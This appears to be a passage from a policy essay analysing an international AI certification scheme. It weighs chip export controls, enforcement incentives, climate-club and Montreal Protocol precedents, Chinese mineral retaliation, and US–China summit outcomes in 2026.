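When one country refuses a sale, another has a chance to make it. The usual reply is that a few companies in a few countries control the supply of advanced chips, so the governments of those countries could agree not to make sales that another has refused.

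The greater danger is that the United States, the leading supplier, reverses its policy. The same week that the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on remote access, President Trump told Fox News that Nvidia might be able to sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Dutch or Taiwanese officials would find it hard to defend their own companies' losses if they expected Washington to reopen the market. A certification law would make sudden changes harder, but Congress would have to pass it, and a later Congress could repeal it.

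### Compliance must restore access

Suppliers could still refuse chips to a certified country for other reasons, as the United States probably would with China. If Norland expected a 50% chance of refusal even if it were certified, complying would be worth half as much, or $2.1 billion, and if it were sure of refusal, complying would bring it no chips.

China's position on the most advanced chips is close to the last case. Bessent said the H200 was still the best chip China could buy, and Trump would allow sales of Blackwell chips only once they were no longer the most advanced. Neither limit depends on how China treats dangerous models.

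The United States could answer this objection by separating military controls from safety rules. It could publish a list of chips that it will not export to China on military grounds, and make access to everything else depend on a safety certificate, including older chips, rented computing power for civilian companies, and the American market for AI products. China would then have something to gain from certification, provided it believed that American officials would not keep moving items onto the military list.

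### The certificate must reflect real conduct

Governments could pass model laws and then fail to apply them, as many have done under the Financial Action Task Force. A government that sets up a convincing imitation of a regulator is less likely to be caught. If the chance of detection were 20% instead of 70%, Norland would lose only $1.2 billion on average by cheating, and pretending to comply could be its cheapest option.

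Trager and colleagues would have the IAIO assess results as well as laws. Anyone with access to a released AI model can also test it, which provides an outside check that bank supervision lacks. If a model from a certified country readily explains how to make a weapon, the IAIO would have reason to question that country's regulator. But outsiders cannot test a model that a company uses only internally, so auditors would still depend on the national regulator for information about such models.

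### Enforcers must be able to bear their losses

Under the strong version of the plan, a country that keeps trading with uncertified countries risks its own certificate. Suppose enforcement costs a member $2 billion a year in lost trade. If it quietly stops enforcing, there is a 30% chance that it loses a certificate worth $10 billion:

0.3 × $10 billion = $3 billion

The expected penalty is larger than the saving, so the member continues to enforce. If a large market then leaves the scheme and the certificate is worth only half as much, the result changes:

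0.3 × $5 billion = $1.5 billion

It now saves money by giving up. It breaks even when the certificate is worth about $6.7 billion, so enforcement fails once the certificate has lost a third of its value.

This probably understates the problem. To keep its certificate, the member would also have to stop trading with the market that left, though that trade used to be a reason for holding the certificate. If the trade is worth the missing $5 billion, enforcing now costs $7 billion, against an expected penalty of $1.5 billion. Every member that gives up makes the certificate less valuable to the rest, which could cause the "cascade" that Trager and colleagues warn of.

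Enforcement can sustain itself only while the largest markets remain members. They would have a reason to stay, since a member that left would lose free access to all the other members' markets. The scheme could allow trade with a departing member to continue for a few years. This would give the others time to persuade it to return, but would also weaken the incentive to stay.

### What the climate-club model adds

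Economists have studied the same problem in climate policy. Every country benefits when others cut emissions, so each is tempted to leave the cuts to others. Under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, rich countries agreed to cut emissions to 5% below 1990 levels, as *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding* in Issues in Science and Technology recounts. The United States never ratified it, Canada withdrew, and neither faced a trade penalty.

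William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, proposed a club whose members would adopt a minimum carbon price and put a tariff on imports from outsiders. His *Climate Clubs* (2015) combined economic theory with a model of the world economy. It found that without penalties, the only stable coalitions were ones that barely cut emissions, but that small trade penalties could hold together a large coalition making deep cuts. According to the research institute IIASA's report on one of his lectures, *William Nordhaus a new model for climate treaties* (2014), the tariff would apply to everything an outsider sold, and countries were more willing to join when the required carbon price was low. A demanding AI standard would likewise attract fewer members.

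A later study, *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Lashkaripour, 2025), supports the idea of penalising countries instead of individual products. In its model of world trade, carbon border taxes, added to existing tariffs, achieved only 3.4% of what a globally optimal carbon price would. A Nordhaus club, which taxes outsiders to make them join, achieved 33% to 68%. The EU's AI Act is more like the border tax, because it judges providers instead of countries.

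The climate results are weak evidence about whether governments would accept the losses that the AI plan requires. A club member may gain by punishing an outsider with a tariff, because the tariff brings in revenue and a large importer can sometimes make foreign sellers lower their prices, whereas a country that bans chip exports loses the sales and collects nothing.

The models also differ on how large a club could grow. *Climate Clubs, Participation and Efficiency* (Dutta and Mateen, 2025) models a club as a formal game and finds that at most three countries would join without payments between countries. If members paid non-members, the club could grow to half of all countries, and if non-members could pay as well, all countries might join. Nobody has tested either model on a real club with penalties. The G7 countries launched a "Climate Club" in 2022, but it puts no tariffs on non-members.

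### The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with outsiders

The best real example is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals. From 1990 its parties could not import the main listed chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and from 1993 they could not export them to those countries. Exclusion depended on conduct, since a country that showed it was meeting the limits could go on trading without signing.

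Every member of the United Nations had joined the Montreal Protocol by 2009. Earth.Org's *Lessons for COP30* reports that the treaty has phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances and treats it as an exception among environmental treaties. Its trade ban on non-members probably persuaded some countries that exported refrigerators and electronics to join, because they needed both the chemicals and foreign customers.

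But governments had reasons to join besides the threats. China and India stayed out until the parties agreed in 1990 to create a fund that would pay developing countries' extra costs. Developing countries also got ten more years to comply. The United States expected large benefits from the treaty, mainly fewer skin cancers. Nobody can say how much of the treaty's success came from the ban alone.

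Chemical companies helped the Montreal Protocol by developing substitutes for the banned substances, which made complying cheaper. Substitutes would hurt an AI scheme, because countries denied access by certified countries could use Chinese chips and open models instead, and so would lose less by not complying.

### What a review of treaties found

Trager and colleagues also rely on *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022), which reviewed 224 studies and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. It found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently did what governments intended. In other fields, including the environment, human rights and security, enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature governments could change that showed any potential to make treaties work better.

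The review offers weaker support than the certification paper suggests. In a footnote, Trager and colleagues cite it as evidence that agreements work best when they tie enforcement to trade and finance laws, but the review's finding is a different one, that treaties about trade and finance work. Governments may comply with trade treaties because they profit directly from them. An AI certificate would use trade to enforce a safety rule, so it belongs with the treaties for which enforcement looks promising but is unproven. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by two of the review's researchers, Poirier and Hoffman, concludes only that enforcement mechanisms "could" make such treaties more effective.

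The review also found that successful treaties worked mainly by changing what governments regarded as normal, not through long legal processes. If that holds for AI, a certifier might influence governments by publishing clear standards, even before any country loses trade.

### How China could answer exclusion

China objects to the kind of group that would probably start such a scheme. After ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration in November 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings in AI and dividing countries by ideology (VOA, 2026).

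China can also make exclusion expensive. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) describes how the dispute developed:

- In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, a move widely seen as retaliation for wider chip controls.
- In April 2025 it put controls on seven rare-earth elements, which manufacturers need for powerful magnets, and in October it added more.
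- After Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a truce, it suspended several of these measures for a year from November 2025.

According to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), China's mineral export controls helped push Washington to back down in the 2025 trade war. That year China produced 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80% of its natural graphite. China has suspended its ban on mineral exports to the US until 27 January 2027 and its additional rare-earth controls until 10 January, but it still requires licences for these minerals and forbids sales to American military users. China's commerce ministry said that the November rule on remote access broke understandings between the two leaders, and threatened countermeasures.

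Retaliation raises the cost of enforcement. If China withheld minerals worth another $1.5 billion to the member in the earlier example, enforcement would cost $3.5 billion instead of $2 billion. This would exceed the $3 billion expected penalty, so the member would give up enforcing even if no large market had left.

The truce also illustrates the risk of letting Washington issue the certificates. The two governments are extending parts of it two months at a time while they argue about tariffs. If Washington decided whether China was certified, a president could offer certification in return for soybean purchases or withdraw it during a tariff dispute. An independent certifier would prevent this only if the president had no power to ignore its findings.

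### What the Shenzhen meeting produced

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, for the third time that year. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, AsiaOne reported. In its account, China promised greater cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The Chinese state outlet Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) mentions an agreement on basic safeguards but does not specify any.

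The certification plan leaves out military AI, which would also be very difficult to verify. Schwab and colleagues excluded defence from their survey of AI rules partly because governments often keep those rules secret, and outsiders cannot tell whether a rule is secret or does not exist.

Talks on civilian risks have moved slowly. Trump and Xi agreed at their September summit to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). VOA reported that in mid-November an emergency mechanism for reporting serious AI incidents was still not working, and senior officials mostly contacted each other directly. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent had said that the two countries would also discuss sharing ways of testing advanced systems. Sharing test methods would help a certifier more than a general promise of safety, because rivals could hardly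 accept each other's certificates without trusting the tests behind them.

### The concerns of states without frontier firms

Most countries have no frontier developer, so they would lose little by requiring a licence for frontier models, but they could lose far more from a ban on trade with uncertified countries. If China were uncertified, members would have to give up Chinese AI, including open models that their companies can run without paying a developer. A poor country might reasonably choose to keep using those free models rather than seek certification.

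These countries also worry about having no say in rules that affect them. Trager and colleagues propose giving them seats on the IAIO's board and having the IAIO or another body share the benefits of safe AI. But a seat gives them less influence if the largest members can threaten to leave whenever they lose a vote.

Cost is another concern, but a single organisation could reduce it. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) points out that poorer governments struggle to send experts to many separate bodies and report to each of them. States may also need practical help to comply. After ICAO audited the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained its staff, and France, Britain and Singapore provided courses. An IAIO could offer similar help before a country's first audit. Judging by the Montreal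 Protocol's fund, it should also offer money, or perhaps access to computing power.

### Who could decertify the United States

The IAIO could in principle refuse a certificate to the United States, which has no national licensing system for frontier AI. The other members would then have to give up American models and Nvidia's chips. Suppose this would cost one member $20 billion a year, while its own certificate, without the American market, is worth $5 billion. That member would rather keep trading and lose its certificate, even if it were certain to be caught.

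The allies have some power over the United States if they act together, because American chip designers depend on Taiwanese factories, Dutch machines and South Korean memory. But Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military protection, and the Netherlands belongs to NATO, which the United States leads, so all three are very unlikely to cut off American companies over a failed audit.

The EU, for example, could more credibly threaten to bar particular American models from its market, but that would mean judging individual models instead of the country. For the foreseeable future, only American voters and politicians could make the United States meet a country-wide standard, and other governments would have to decide whether to join a scheme in which they could not punish the strongest member.

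### Starting with a club or with both rivals

A group of allies would find it easier to agree. The Cihon, Maas and Kemp paper describes a trade-off between breadth and depth, in which strict rules put countries off and wide membership weakens the rules. Negotiators made much of the 2015 Paris climate agreement non-binding so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later left anyway. Larger groups also take longer to agree. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree tariff cuts of 26%. In the round of talks that began in 1986, 125 countries took 91 months to agree cuts of 38%.

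Trager and colleagues note that large negotiations can be quick, citing the Chicago Convention on aviation, which 52 governments agreed in about a month in 1944. But Cihon and colleagues argue that talks on new technology are especially hard when a few states have much more at stake than the rest, or know much more about it. Both conditions apply to AI. Cihon and colleagues also warn that the failure of a prominent international body could discredit better proposals that come later.

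Other proposals would start with the leading AI countries. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that fears superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, published a draft agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to limit the size of training runs. Members would track chips, verify how people used them, and ban some research. The agreement would stop either country from racing ahead while the other held back. The institute acknowledges that the political will for it does not exist yet.

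*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes something closer to certification. Developers that train models with more than a set amount of computation would need strict oversight, and an international network of AI safety institutes would audit their models, security and management. The network could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. A pause would deal with a dangerous model faster than a trade ban, but the United States and China would have to let the network pause development at their leading companies.

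Drafts of this kind often assume that each country has a regulator independent of its political leaders. China does not have one and is unlikely to create one for a treaty. Its local officials also have reasons to protect companies that bring growth. A standard based on whether the regulator can detect and stop a breach would suit China better than one that requires independence. Civil nuclear power is a partial precedent, since international inspectors work alongside Chinese agencies that answer to the government.

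As Chinese chips improve, exclusion will cut off a smaller share of what China needs, so a club that hopes to bring China in later will have less to offer it each year. But an agreement between the rivals does not depend on exclusion in the same way, because each would accept limits in return for limits on the other.

The best chance may be to pursue both a broad agreement and a smaller club, as Trager and colleagues suggest. They think the option of a smaller club could make a broad agreement easier to reach, since countries that delay might find that others have written the rules. China would probably take that option seriously only if the club promised in advance to admit any country that met its standard.
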